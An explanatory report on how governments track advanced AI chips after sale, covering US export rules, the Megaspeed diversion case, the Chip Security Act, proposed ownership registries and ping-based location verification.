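# Ownership-transfer reports and on-chip location checks for tracking AI chips

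## Why governments want to know where AI chips are and who holds them

Ownership-transfer reports and on-chip location checks are two ways of keeping track of AI chips after their first sale. An AI chip, also called an AI accelerator, is a processor built to train or run large AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which suit AI because they do thousands of simple multiplications at once. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of these chips or more, wired together in data centres, so a government that wants to hold back a rival's AI programme can try to limit how many the rival gets. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, through the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

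The official reason, given in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the latest rule in the series, is that enough computing power lets a country train and run models that help with weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. But an export licence governs a particular transaction. BIS can refuse a shipment to Shenzhen, but it has far less control over chips that are shipped to Singapore and sent on to Shenzhen two months later.

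### How a chip reaches its user

Nvidia, the American company that leads the market, often has no direct dealings with the end users of its chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, described the supply chain to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. According to the Deccan Chronicle's *Computers Being Smuggled With Our Chips* (2026), he said Nvidia sells chips to computer manufacturers, which build them into servers with other companies' parts and supply these to data centres and cloud providers. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told Tavenner (2026) about a longer chain, in which chips pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before reaching the end user. He said each of those sales is an opportunity for smuggling.

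Each seller in the supply chain deals only with the next buyer. Nvidia may know the server maker well, and the server maker may know the distributor, but the distributor may know only the company name and delivery address of the reseller's customer. A smuggler needs just one seller in the chain who does not check buyers carefully. American officers also have few chances to inspect or stop a shipment, because American companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad but factories outside the United States make them.

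Diversion is the movement of a chip to a place, owner or use that its export authorisation does not allow. The case that dominated the December hearings, involving the Singapore company Megaspeed, shows why the definition has to cover more than smuggling across a border. Chris McGuire's *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, recounts the company's history, drawing partly on reporting by the New York Times. In late 2023 the Commerce Department tightened its controls to block sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they were buying. Three weeks later Megaspeed passed to a newly incorporated Singapore owner, and four days after that it became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers and no record of running data centres, and it finished the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then secured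 a commitment from the Chinese company Alibaba and billions of dollars in financing, and bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. Suppliers shipped them without a licence because on paper the buyer was Singaporean.

Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers. Huang testified that he had not known of any diversion by Megaspeed at the time and could not answer for his customers' choice of buyers. Investigators have not yet established what Nvidia knew.

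### How many chips get through

Huang told the senators that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). The scale of the smuggling is much less certain, but Tavenner cites an estimate of more than 450,000 advanced AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. Together, those chips would have about as much computing power as one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026.

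Analysts estimate such totals in two steps. First, they get a minimum by adding up the chips in the more than ten smuggling schemes that US Department of Justice indictments and investigative journalism have exposed. Then they estimate how much smuggling has gone undetected. Researchers at the institute Epoch AI and at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, have built statistical models to do this. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from this second step. The true total is twice the known minimum if half of all smuggling goes undetected, and ten times the minimum if nine-tenths does. The known cases are also unlikely to be a representative sample, since careless smugglers presumably get caught more often than careful ones.

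A second figure comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis, whose data put the restricted Nvidia chips that have reached China at more than 1.5 gigawatts of electrical power, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is around a million chips. This rough conversion gives roughly double the other estimate, though the two may cover different years and generations of chip.

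BIS currently looks for diversion using trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips from industry, voluntary disclosures by companies and visits to foreign sites, known as end-use checks. Feldgoise says these methods have detected real cases and thinks the realistic goal is to break up large smuggling rings, since no agency could stop every sale. But the methods do not give BIS a running list of chips. At the hearing, senators repeatedly pressed Huang on how many chips had gone to Megaspeed and, according to McGuire, got evasive answers. McGuire now wants investigators to work with Nvidia and all of its customers to reconstruct how many chips went to which data centres. An up-to-date register would have made much of that work unnecessary.

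### What US rules forbid as of December 2026

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is an interim final rule, so it already binds companies even though BIS is taking public comments until 19 January 2027. Following an executive order, it replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", but the chips are the same. The rule applies to three kinds of transaction. An export sends a chip out of the United States, and a reexport sends it from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer changes the chip's user or use within a single foreign country, so a chip can need a new licence without crossing a border.

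Whether a transaction needs a licence depends partly on the destination. BIS already required licences for advanced chips going to Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The November rule extends this requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion unacceptable. Companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent can still receive chips in those five countries without a licence if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. For most other countries, the destination alone does not trigger a licence requirement. BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required licences worldwide, and the November rule formally scraps it.

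Under the headquarters test, a firm needs a licence to send advanced chips to any business that has its headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau, or whose ultimate parent does, even if the chips are going to Tokyo or Frankfurt. The test came in three weeks before Megaspeed changed hands. But the controls do not prohibit sales to Chinese firms inside the United States, as McGuire points out in the Council on Foreign Relations article. Aivres, the American affiliate of the blacklisted Chinese server maker Inspur, can therefore buy AI chips without a licence, and it had been one of Megaspeed's main suppliers.

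In November, BIS added a licence requirement for sellers with "knowledge" that their chips will go into a data centre supplying a significant volume of computing to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. Renting out chips had been lawful, so a Chinese company that could not buy a chip could rent one in Malaysia. The law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) recounts BIS's 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing power through the cloud fell outside its regulations, a position BIS reaffirmed in 2014.

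Another law firm's analysis, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), gives the threshold as 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, manages about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

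990 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The limit is about 760 H100s, or 95 of the usual eight-chip servers, whereas a large training cluster has tens of thousands of chips. An operator cannot stay under the limit by spreading a customer's work across several buildings, because the rule counts data centres that share workloads and data as a single system. An owner who bought chips for a permitted purpose and later starts renting them to Chinese companies above the limit needs a licence at that point, even if that owner had no part in the original export. Data centres that were already renting at this scale have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or face future export restrictions. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies run, are exempt.

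Morrison Foerster also warns that the rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about whether earlier deployments of this kind were legal, which could matter a good deal to anyone under investigation over such a deployment.

Suppose a Japanese company owns 1,000 H100s in a data centre in Osaka. Japan is not on the destination list, and the arrangement needs no licence. If the company ships the chips to Shenzhen, it breaches the destination test. If it sells them to the Japanese subsidiary of a Chinese firm, it breaches the headquarters test. If it keeps them and rents 800 to a Chinese AI developer, it exceeds the computing threshold. In the last two cases, the chips never leave Osaka. Senator Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Banking Committee, described similar routes when he opened the hearing, citing smuggling, third-country intermediaries and "remote access workarounds"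 (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

### Two kinds of record

A transfer report is a statement that someone files with an authority or registry when a chip changes owner or holder. The natural place for these reports is a chip registry, a database that lists each chip with its current owner and its declared site, meaning the address where the owner or exporter says the chip is installed. A report can include any details the form has a field for, such as the buyer's parent company and the purpose of the sale. People supply all of this information, so its accuracy depends on their honesty and care.

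Location attestation relies on the chip's own hardware. Each chip signs messages with a device identity key, a secret number unique to that chip. A signed message, called an attestation, proves which chip sent it and what firmware (built-in control software) that chip is running. In ping-based location verification, a trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within ten milliseconds must have come from a chip less than about 1,500 kilometres away. Chip-tracking software is already spreading before any law requires it. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported that Nvidia will require neoclouds (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to adopt its Fleet Intelligence tracking software.

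Some argue that attested location makes ownership-transfer reports redundant. The person filing a report often has a motive to lie in it, and a false form is easy to produce. The controls exist to keep chips out of China, and timing a chip's reply can test directly whether it is there. On this view, a report adds an unverified claim to a measurement and creates a good deal of paperwork for honest traders.

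Supporters of ownership reports would point to the data centre in Osaka. A timed reply limits where a chip can be, but it doesn't show who bought the chip, who controls the buyer or why the chip changed hands. Two of the three licence tests depend on facts like these, and reports are a way to get them on record. Megaspeed is an awkward case for this view because the company itself changed hands in November 2023. A report due only when a chip gets a new owner would have missed that change, and later reports on the company's purchases could truthfully have named a Singaporean buyer. Reports would reveal who controls the buyer only if the form asked for the ultimate parent and somebody checked the answer.

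### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to legislating on part of this. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to ensure that exported AI chips carry some means of detecting diversion. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by voice vote on 26 March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026), a week after a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer was indicted for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. By July its supporters had found a way to advance it through the National Defense Authorization Act, a defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that the Senate's version would include it, along with the AI Overwatch Act, on chip sales to China, and the MATCH Act, on chipmaking equipment.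 The House passed its own defence bill on 22 July. In August, three conservative groups wrote to House leaders urging them to pass all three chip bills, according to Chalfant's *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs* (2026).

On 3 December, shortly before the Huang hearing, Scott gave the plan the last approval it needed from lawmakers. Faisal reported the next day that negotiators might release the defence package within the week. On 5 December, McGuire said Congress was "likely to pass" three export-control measures by the end of the year, so the Act was not yet law. Its final wording may differ from the committee's.

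Rehman (2026), a self-described layperson, quotes the committee's version of the bill at length in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. That version defines a "chip security mechanism" broadly, letting the Commerce Department choose among about four options, including ping-based location verification and periodic on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination. That breadth is a weakness if the CSET researchers are right. They judged five families of methods on whether they were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and found that only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria. Inventory management software failed on security. Rehman also objects that "periodic" audits are not necessarily unannounced. An owner with warning could hide missing chips, perhaps by borrowing servers to fill the empty racks.

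The bill would also require companies to notify BIS when there is evidence of tampering, or when a mechanism still cannot confirm, after a reasonable time for checks and repairs, that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination. This requirement is unusually broad, because it could apply to a chip that has merely stopped responding.

The bill would give Commerce a long time to act. Commerce would have one year from enactment to require the basic mechanisms, up from 180 days in the May 2025 version, and one year to issue the notification rule. It would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and, if it chose to require them, up to two more years to do so. If the bill were enacted in December 2026, the basic mechanisms could arrive as late as December 2027 and the stronger ones as late as December 2030. Rehman suggests pressing Commerce to act before these deadlines.

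Most of this concerns where chips are rather than who holds them. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, described the goal as having every exported chip "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". Section 6(c) would let Commerce keep a record of the location and end user of every exported advanced chip, in effect a chip registry, but would not require it to. Rehman thinks it should, both to help enforcement now and because such records could one day help verify an international treaty on AI. If the clause is enacted as written and Commerce doesn't use it, the United States will have a mandatory check for diverted chips but no standing list of who owns them.

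## What an ownership-transfer report records and why it might be believed

The United States has no general rule requiring everyone who resells an AI chip to report the sale. It requires narrower filings, most of which cover goods crossing a border. Some of these filings list every unit's serial number, but BIS designed them for other kinds of equipment.

### Filings that companies already make

The most common filing is the export declaration, called Electronic Export Information, which the exporter or its freight agent sends to the US government before goods leave the country. It covers the parties, the destination, the type and quantity of goods, their value and any licence, but doesn't list each chip separately. Goods that never pass through the United States, such as a server shipped straight from a Taiwanese factory to Malaysia, don't need a US declaration, even if US controls apply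 to the chips inside.

In a signed end-user statement, the buyer describes the goods, states who will use them and for what, and usually promises not to pass them on without permission. Sellers collect these statements before shipping, and licensing agencies can ask for them with an application. The statements normally describe the consignment as a whole, so 64 chips might appear as "8 servers".

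The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) collects more detail on some other goods. Under *Part 743* of its regulations, which covers special reports, exporters of high-performance computers to certain countries must list serial numbers after shipping. Anyone who exports more than 100 thermal imaging cameras without an individual licence must do the same, even for exports to close US allies. The table compares these reports, as they stood in March 2026, with the more general filings.

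| Filing | Who files, and when | Main contents | Lists individual units? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export declaration | Exporter or its agent, before departure | Parties, destination, type, quantity, value, licence | No |
| End-user statement | Buyer, before shipment or with a licence application | Goods, user, purpose | Not normally |
| High-performance computer report | Exporter, by the end of the month after export | Exporter, end user, carrier, waybill number, model | Yes |
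| Thermal camera report | Exporter, within a month of the end of each half-year | Exporter, consignee or end user, model, quantity | Yes, if the camera has a serial number |
| Foundry report on AI chips | Chip factory, within 30 days of the end of each quarter | Chip designer, customer-vetting form, product name, quantity | No |

The foundry report is the only one in the table written specifically for AI chips, and it covers the first sale in the supply chain. A foundry is a factory that makes chips to another company's design. It tells BIS how many chips it sold to the designer, possibly before anyone knows which data centre they will end up in. Foundries can leave out sales to some designers that BIS has already approved.

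Other chip rules have had the same gap after the first sale. In 2023 BIS began requiring companies to notify it before exporting "gray-zone" chips, those just below the performance limits, to China and other arms-embargoed countries. According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Launches Process for New Chip Export Notification Requirement* (2023), the notice had to include the chip's total processing performance, its performance density (roughly, performance for each unit of chip area), and a data sheet or similar document. These details identify the chip's model but not the individual chip. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) then set out a separate exception for transfers within those countries that required no notification, so a buyer in China could resell the chips there without BIS being notified.

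A rule in the Federal Register (2026) on licensed chip sales to China relies on totals as well. It caps a product's shipments to China and Macau at half the volume shipped to customers for use in the United States. It also requires the recipient in China to vet its customers so that unauthorised parties cannot use the chips remotely. To meet the cap, the seller needs an accurate count of shipments but doesn't need to know where each chip is a year later.

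Malaysia is suspected of being one of the main routes for smuggled chips. In July 2025, its trade ministry announced that anyone exporting high-performance AI chips of US origin, or moving them through the country, would need a permit, and it pointed to a legal duty to notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance. Advance notice gives officials time to stop a suspicious shipment, which a report filed afterward cannot do. But the announcement didn't create a register of chips that stay in Malaysia, and two Malaysian companies could trade servers with each other without triggering either requirement.

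The newest American reporting duty comes closest to a true transfer report. It is a condition of the November 2026 exemption for US-headquartered buyers in Malaysia and four other countries. According to Morrison Foerster, whoever sends the chips (the exporter, reexporter or transferor) must file the report. The condition covers transactions within the five countries as well as shipments into them, so an American cloud company that sells servers to another inside Malaysia has to report the sale. The Bureau of Industry and Security calls the filing an "Exclusion Note Submission" and posts instructions on its website, with a warning that they may change.

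Sellers have a good reason to file because the exemption depends on the report. A seller who doesn't file has made an unlicensed transfer, and BIS can bring a case without first proving that the chips went anywhere improper. However, the reports miss sales from the five countries to destinations that don't require a licence. If the American company in Malaysia sells its servers to a Japanese firm in Japan, it needs no exemption and doesn't have to file a report, so the last report BIS received would still show the servers in Malaysia.

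### Proposals for a record that follows the chip

Several researchers have proposed closing this gap by requiring every resale to be reported. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) suggests an international registry in which each chip has a unique identifier and producers, sellers and resellers report all transfers. Governments could then add up how much computing power each company and country holds.

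*Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy*, written by the research group Convergence Analysis before the 2024 US elections, describes a more specifically American version. BIS would run a register in which manufacturers enter new chips and owners report later transfers. Registering new chips looked easy, because Nvidia and AMD had more than 95% of the market and BIS could work with two or three companies. Transfers were harder because, although the US government had long required American organisations to report transfers of weapons and military technology, the group found no precedent for requiring two foreign organisations to report a sale between them. BIS could threaten to cut off companies that refused, using its claim to jurisdiction over foreign-made goods that depend on American technology. The group expected allies to object to this as overreach, and warned that BIS lacked the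 money to run such a system.

The November rule overcomes a small part of that obstacle. A foreign distributor selling to an American company's data centre in Thailand must now report the sale or obtain a licence. BIS exempts sellers from the licence requirement in return for the report, but so far only when the buyer has an American headquarters or parent, and BIS presumably worries least about those buyers.

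Convergence Analysis also considered security features on the chips themselves. It concluded that the government was unlikely to require them soon because they were difficult to build and could probably be bypassed. Congress has since moved toward requiring a security mechanism through the Chip Security Act, which would leave a registry optional.

The most detailed design for a registry would have an international non-profit body run it. The manufacturer registers each chip when it is made. When a chip is sold, at least the buyer must confirm the transfer, because a seller could otherwise claim to have passed on chips that it still had. Ideally both sides confirm it, within about seven days. Companies prove their identity once, when they open an account, and declare who really owns them. The register also records rentals, as well as chips that are lost, stolen or destroyed. For small sales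 to low-risk buyers, such as people who want a graphics card for video games, it records only a simple note, such as the shop's order number, and tracking stops there.

This design adds a deposit to give owners a reason to keep their entries current. The chip's developer pays perhaps 5% of its price, and whoever owns the chip gets the money back in five yearly instalments. On a $40,000 chip the deposit is $2,000, or $400 a year. If nobody claims an instalment, something may be wrong, and the registry can start its inquiries with the last known owner. The $400 is enough to get an honest company to fill in a form, but losing it would hardly matter to a smuggler who can sell the chip at a large mark-up.

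In 2025, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security proposed a lighter requirement, described in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs New AI Chip Notification Requirement, Whistleblower Program, Researchers Say*. Companies would notify BIS of any change in ownership or location that involves a foreign party or place and more than 100 items in export category 4A090. They would do so no later than one month after the transaction starts, and BIS would keep the notices in a database. Including location changes improves on a pure ownership report because a company can move its own servers to another country without selling anything.

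The threshold is the rule's weak point because Category 4A090 covers computers and assemblies containing advanced chips. One "item" can be a whole server, and 100 eight-chip servers hold 800 chips. A trader could also split a large sale into lots of 100, unless the rule added up related transactions. The threshold means fewer forms for small buyers but leaves a known way around the rule. Grunewald and Fist also recommended that chip designers build in location verification, so they did not think the notices would be enough by themselves.

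None of these proposals had become US law by early December 2026. The closest requirements in force are the reporting condition for the five countries, which covers only some chips, and the older reports on computers and cameras, which list serial numbers but do not track items after the first export.

### Why anyone would believe a filing

A false report is easy to write, but filing it makes a person answerable for the claim. The high-performance computer report ends with a line for the exporter to sign, date and certify, and a false certification can be a crime. A freight clerk or finance director may go along with a vague arrangement but refuse to certify a delivery that never happened.

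Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, the exporter certifies that the report is accurate "to the best of his or her knowledge", so a distributor who has never looked into a buyer can honestly sign it. The signature is stronger evidence that the report is accurate if the signatory had a duty to investigate the buyer.

The vetting form that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets out for foundries shows how to create a duty to check customers, because a foundry can't complete it honestly without checking. The form lists yes-or-no questions about the customer, and the foundry has to explain how it resolved each "yes". The questions include whether the company lacks a website or gives an invalid address, whether a parent or ultimate beneficial owner is headquartered in an arms-embargoed country, and whether the order is too large for a company of that size.

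Megaspeed's orders far exceeded its cash, so it would have had trouble with the question about size on the BIS form. But BIS wrote that form for chip designers ordering from a foundry, and Megaspeed was buying finished servers.

A second safeguard is to require the buyer to confirm the transfer. Suppose a seller falsely reports passing 64 chips to a university. The university would have to lie too for the registry to accept the report, and it has little reason to take responsibility for chips it never received. The seller wants the chips off its record and the buyer doesn't want to answer for missing ones, so each has a reason to correct the other's mistakes. Confirmation also catches honest errors, such as a mistyped serial number, before they are copied into later entries.

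The sale also creates records outside the registry. The buyer pays through a bank, a carrier issues a waybill, an insurer may cover the shipment, and both companies enter the deal in their accounts. Anyone who files a false report has to make it match all of these records, including those other people hold. If the report has a field for the invoice or waybill number, an auditor can use it to find the documents. The foundry form lists several warning signs in them: invoices that name other companies, payments from countries not involved in the deal, and prices well above the market rate. It also includes a question about whether a freight company is listed as the final destination, since freight companies rarely train AI models.

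Employees can also contradict a report, and Grunewald and Fist propose rewarding them for it. The rewards would be modelled on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the penalty. They would also let private individuals sue violators on the government's behalf. According to Export Compliance Daily, such suits made up about 70% of cases in 2022 under the False Claims Act, an American law against defrauding the government, and brought in about 90% of the $2.2 billion recovered. Chip smuggling differs from defrauding the government, and a worker in Malaysia may doubt that an American law would protect them. But moving several thousand chips takes warehouse staff, drivers and accountants, and a false report contains specific claims that any of them could disprove.

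### Where these safeguards stop

These reasons to believe a report assume that the buyer and seller are separate and that someone has something to lose if the report is false. A smuggler can set up one shell company to sell the chips and another to buy them. Both companies confirm the transfer on time, and the invoice matches the payment because the smuggler controls both sides. The person who signs may be a hired director with no assets, in a country that won't extradite. The paperwork may be tidier than an honest company's. Even a registry that checks who really owns each company may be fooled, because the smuggler can usually find a relative or an employee to name as the owner.

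The easiest way to hide a sale from a registry is not to report it. If neither the seller nor the buyer files a report, the registry entry looks the same as if the owner had kept the chips. Buyer confirmation does not help, because there is no report to confirm. Owners therefore need to account for their chips regularly, such as through a yearly statement of holdings or an inspection. The deposit scheme meets this need only if owners must prove they still have the chips before they can claim their money. If instalments are paid automatically to the registered owner, someone who has secretly sold the chips will keep receiving payments.

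Records also become outdated without anyone lying. Companies merge, go bankrupt or move equipment between buildings, and the employee who knew about the registry leaves. A registry will show a change of control like Megaspeed's only if owners must report changes in their own ownership.

Reporting deadlines add a shorter delay. Under the one-month rule, chips could reach Shenzhen by air weeks before the notice of their first sale was due. Even a seven-day deadline leaves ample time for them to arrive first. Transfer reports are therefore much more useful for working out what happened than for stopping a shipment in transit, unless they are due in advance, as in Malaysia.

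### A 64-chip cluster changes hands

Suppose a registry of the stricter kind exists, with a separate entry for each chip and confirmation by both parties. A Taiwanese server maker sells eight servers, each with eight AI chips, to an American cloud company's data centre in Johor, Malaysia. Eighteen months later the cloud company upgrades and sells all eight to an animation studio in Nagoya, Japan. The studio uses them for a year and then sells them to a broker for cash, and neither side files a report. All 64 entries change together:

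| Event | Registered owner | Ultimate parent | Declared site | Confirmed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sale, March 2027 | Cloud company | American | Johor | Server maker and cloud company |
| Second sale, September 2028 | Animation studio | Japanese | Nagoya | Cloud company and studio |
| Third sale, September 2029, unreported | Animation studio | Japanese | Nagoya | No new confirmation |

Under today's rules, the records would contain much less. The server maker would report the first sale to BIS as a condition of the exemption. It would not file a US export declaration, because the servers never entered the United States. Malaysia would learn of the second sale through its permit system, but no one would have to report it to BIS. The Grunewald and Fist proposal would not cover either sale, because 64 chips fall below the threshold whether BIS counts chips or servers.

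With the registry in place, the unreported sale leaves 64 entries that are wrong but look normal. They don't include the broker, the date or where the servers went, but they still name the studio, which confirmed in 2028 that it had received every one of those chips. If an inspector finds empty racks in Nagoya, the studio must produce the servers, a report of their theft or destruction, or a record of their sale. It must also explain the broker's cash and perhaps $2.5 million of equipment missing from its accounts. It may have claimed a $25,600 deposit instalment on chips it no longer owned.

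The broker has a smaller problem, which is that an honest buyer who checks the registry will see that somebody else owns the chips. The broker can therefore resell them only to people who don't care about that. A Chinese AI developer that plans to run the servers until they wear out probably wouldn't care.

Listing individual chips matters most if the studio sells only part of the cluster. If it sold three of its eight servers, it could borrow three similar ones from another company before an inspection and show the full 64 chips. A registry that recorded only "64 chips, Nagoya" would match what the inspector saw, but one that recorded serial numbers would show that 24 of the chips in the racks belonged to someone else and identify the 24 that were missing.

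## How a chip's location is checked and how precise the answer is

A location check could have exposed the Nagoya studio's unreported sale if the chips were still running and connected to the internet. The leading method is ping-based location verification.

### Timing a signed reply

The landmark server generates a long random number and sends it to the chip as a challenge. The chip signs the number with its device identity key and returns the result. The server checks the signature to establish which chip replied, and records how long the exchange took.

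Each challenge must use a new random number so that nobody can sign it before it arrives. If smugglers could predict the number, they could have a chip in Shenzhen sign it in advance and store the answer on an ordinary computer in Singapore, which could then reply to a Singapore landmark almost immediately.

The signal covers the distance twice, once in each direction, so the limit on the chip's distance is:

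distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

In a millisecond, light travels about 300 km in a vacuum and about 200 km in glass fibre. For a reply that takes 1 millisecond, the two limits are:

300 × 1 ÷ 2 = 150 km at the speed of light in a vacuum

200 × 1 ÷ 2 = 100 km at fibre speed

The fibre figure is tighter, but it holds only if the signal went through fibre. Microwave and satellite links carry signals at close to the speed of light in a vacuum, so a regulator who wants a limit that no equipment can beat has to use the 150 km figure. The chip also needs time to sign, and each millisecond of signing adds 100 km to the fibre limit. The regulator could subtract the usual signing time, but then an owner who sped up the signing could make the chip seem nearer than it was.

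Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a signal needs at least 17 milliseconds for the round trip, even at the speed of light in a vacuum. If a Singapore landmark receives a valid reply in 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 750 km and cannot be in Shenzhen. A smuggler can't get around this by putting a relay computer in Singapore, because the relay still has to forward the challenge to Shenzhen and wait for the signature. The relay would work only if it held a copy of the chip's key, and Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that people with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its key.

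An owner can delay a reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but can't send it before the challenge arrives. A fast reply therefore proves that the chip is near the server. A slow reply shows only that the server can't rule out China, because it could come from a distant chip or from a nearby one with a bad connection.

Even a fast reply does not show which building a chip is in. If a chip answers a landmark server in Singapore in 1 millisecond, the speed of signals in fibre means only that the chip is within 100 km of the server. That area includes all of Singapore, the data centres of southern Johor in Malaysia, and the Indonesian island of Batam. The owner could move the chip among the three countries and still pass the test.

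### Using several landmarks

More landmarks narrow the area, because the chip must lie where all their circles overlap. In 2024, Brass and Aarne proposed timing checks of this kind for AI chips in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). A later implementation plan with the same title drew on interviews with seven academics and set out how to build the system.

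Under this plan, the operator rents landmark servers from existing cloud companies and concentrates them where exporters ship many chips and near the borders of restricted countries. The landmarks then time messages to one another. Since the operator knows how far apart they are, it can work out what distance usually goes with a given delay on real networks, where bends in cables and network equipment add time. The operator then fits a curve that gives a maximum distance for each delay and covers about 95% of the measurements.

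The curve gives much smaller circles than the speed of light does, but it doesn't guarantee that the chip is inside them. About one calibration measurement in twenty falls outside the curve, and a determined owner can defeat it. IAPS points to dark fibre, cable that a company leases for its own use, where signals avoid the congestion and detours of the public internet. Suppose the curve limits a 10-millisecond reply to 500 km because ordinary traffic in the region is slow. A straight private fibre could reach a chip 1,000 km away in the same time, and the check would wrongly place the chip within 500 km. A regulator can guard against this by using the curve for routine monitoring and the speed of light for any claim that a hostile expert might challenge.

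The owner also has to let the landmarks' messages through the company firewall, which normally blocks unexpected messages from outside. Most AI chips can't run the network software themselves, so the server's main processor has to pass the challenge to the AI chip and the signature back. Under the plan, this processor must never be able to sign for the AI chip, because otherwise the owner could leave the processor in Johor and sell the AI chip.

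Each landmark sends perhaps 20 pings and keeps only the fastest reply. Congestion can only add time, so the fastest reply gives the tightest limit on the chip's distance.

The *Location Verification for AI Chips* plan reports that researchers located computers in Europe to within about 100 km using 80 landmarks, and that others achieved similar precision in the United States using 450. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that the CSET researchers put the best case at about 20 miles (32 km). If that figure is a radius, the chip could be anywhere in an area of about 3,200 square kilometres, more than four times the area of Singapore. IAPS gave a range of about 10 km to 1,000 km, depending on the method and other conditions.

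Even a precision of 100 km is enough for many export-control questions, but the distance to the nearest forbidden place matters as much. Singapore is far enough from Shenzhen to leave plenty of room for error. Taipei is only about 250 km from Fuzhou on the Chinese mainland, so a single landmark in Taipei would need a reply from the chip in under 1.7 milliseconds to rule out Fuzhou by the speed of light alone. The plan suggests using more landmarks for such places or adding a secure satellite signal. It also says that accuracy in the permitted countries still needs testing, and good results on the dense networks of Europe and the United States may not carry over to Indonesia.

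### False alarms from slow networks

An honest owner can fail a location check because of how an internet provider routes traffic. Suppose a provider in Johor sends traffic for Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away, through Hong Kong. A round trip that should take around 3 milliseconds would take more than 50, and the circle of possible locations would include much of China. Some cloud companies' private networks can also add delay, so the plan in *Location Verification for AI Chips* gives priority to landmarks with direct connections to the chip owners' providers.

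It is unclear how often network variation would make a legal AI chip look suspicious. The plan accepts that this will happen occasionally but gives no rate. The European result doesn't provide one either, because its figure of under 100 km is a median error. Half the errors were larger, and the median doesn't show by how much. A regulator needs to know the size of the worst few per cent of errors, because the owners of those chips will receive letters.

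The plan's main remedy is to repeat the measurement over hours or days and flag a chip only if the results are consistently suspicious. Suppose 100,000 honest chips each take one test a day and 1% of the tests fail because of passing congestion. That makes 1,000 false alarms a day. If the regulator waits for three failures in a row, and the failures are independent, the rate for each chip falls to one in a million:

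0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

Across 100,000 chips, that is about one false alarm every ten days.

But many failures won't be independent. The detour through Hong Kong could last for months and affect every chip in the building, and repeating the test would produce the same wrong answer each time. To catch this, the plan recommends tracing the route the messages take and asking the internet provider about it. If replies from every chip at a site slow by 40 milliseconds at the same moment, without the chips going offline, someone has probably changed the route, since nobody can move a running server to another country in a second.

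China's internet filtering system may add delay and make it hard to tell which Chinese city a chip is in, but added delay can't make a chip in China appear closer to a landmark in Singapore than it is. Separately, some chips may not answer at all.

### Satellites, cameras, parcels and visits

*Tracking AI Chips*, a 2026 CSET study by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, compares pings with the alternatives on four criteria. Roughly, a method must be verifiable (someone other than the owner can confirm the result), accurate (the result is precise enough to be useful), secure (a cheating owner can't easily fake the result) and repeatable (the regulator can check again later).

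The table gives CSET's overall verdict on each method. The precision figures for satellite and network methods come from IAPS.

| Method | How it works | Precision | Main weakness | Meets all four criteria? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site visit | An inspector goes to the declared site and looks at the chips | The individual rack | Expensive and slow | Yes |
| Ping-based check | Landmark servers time signed replies | About 32 km at best | Can't identify the building | Yes |
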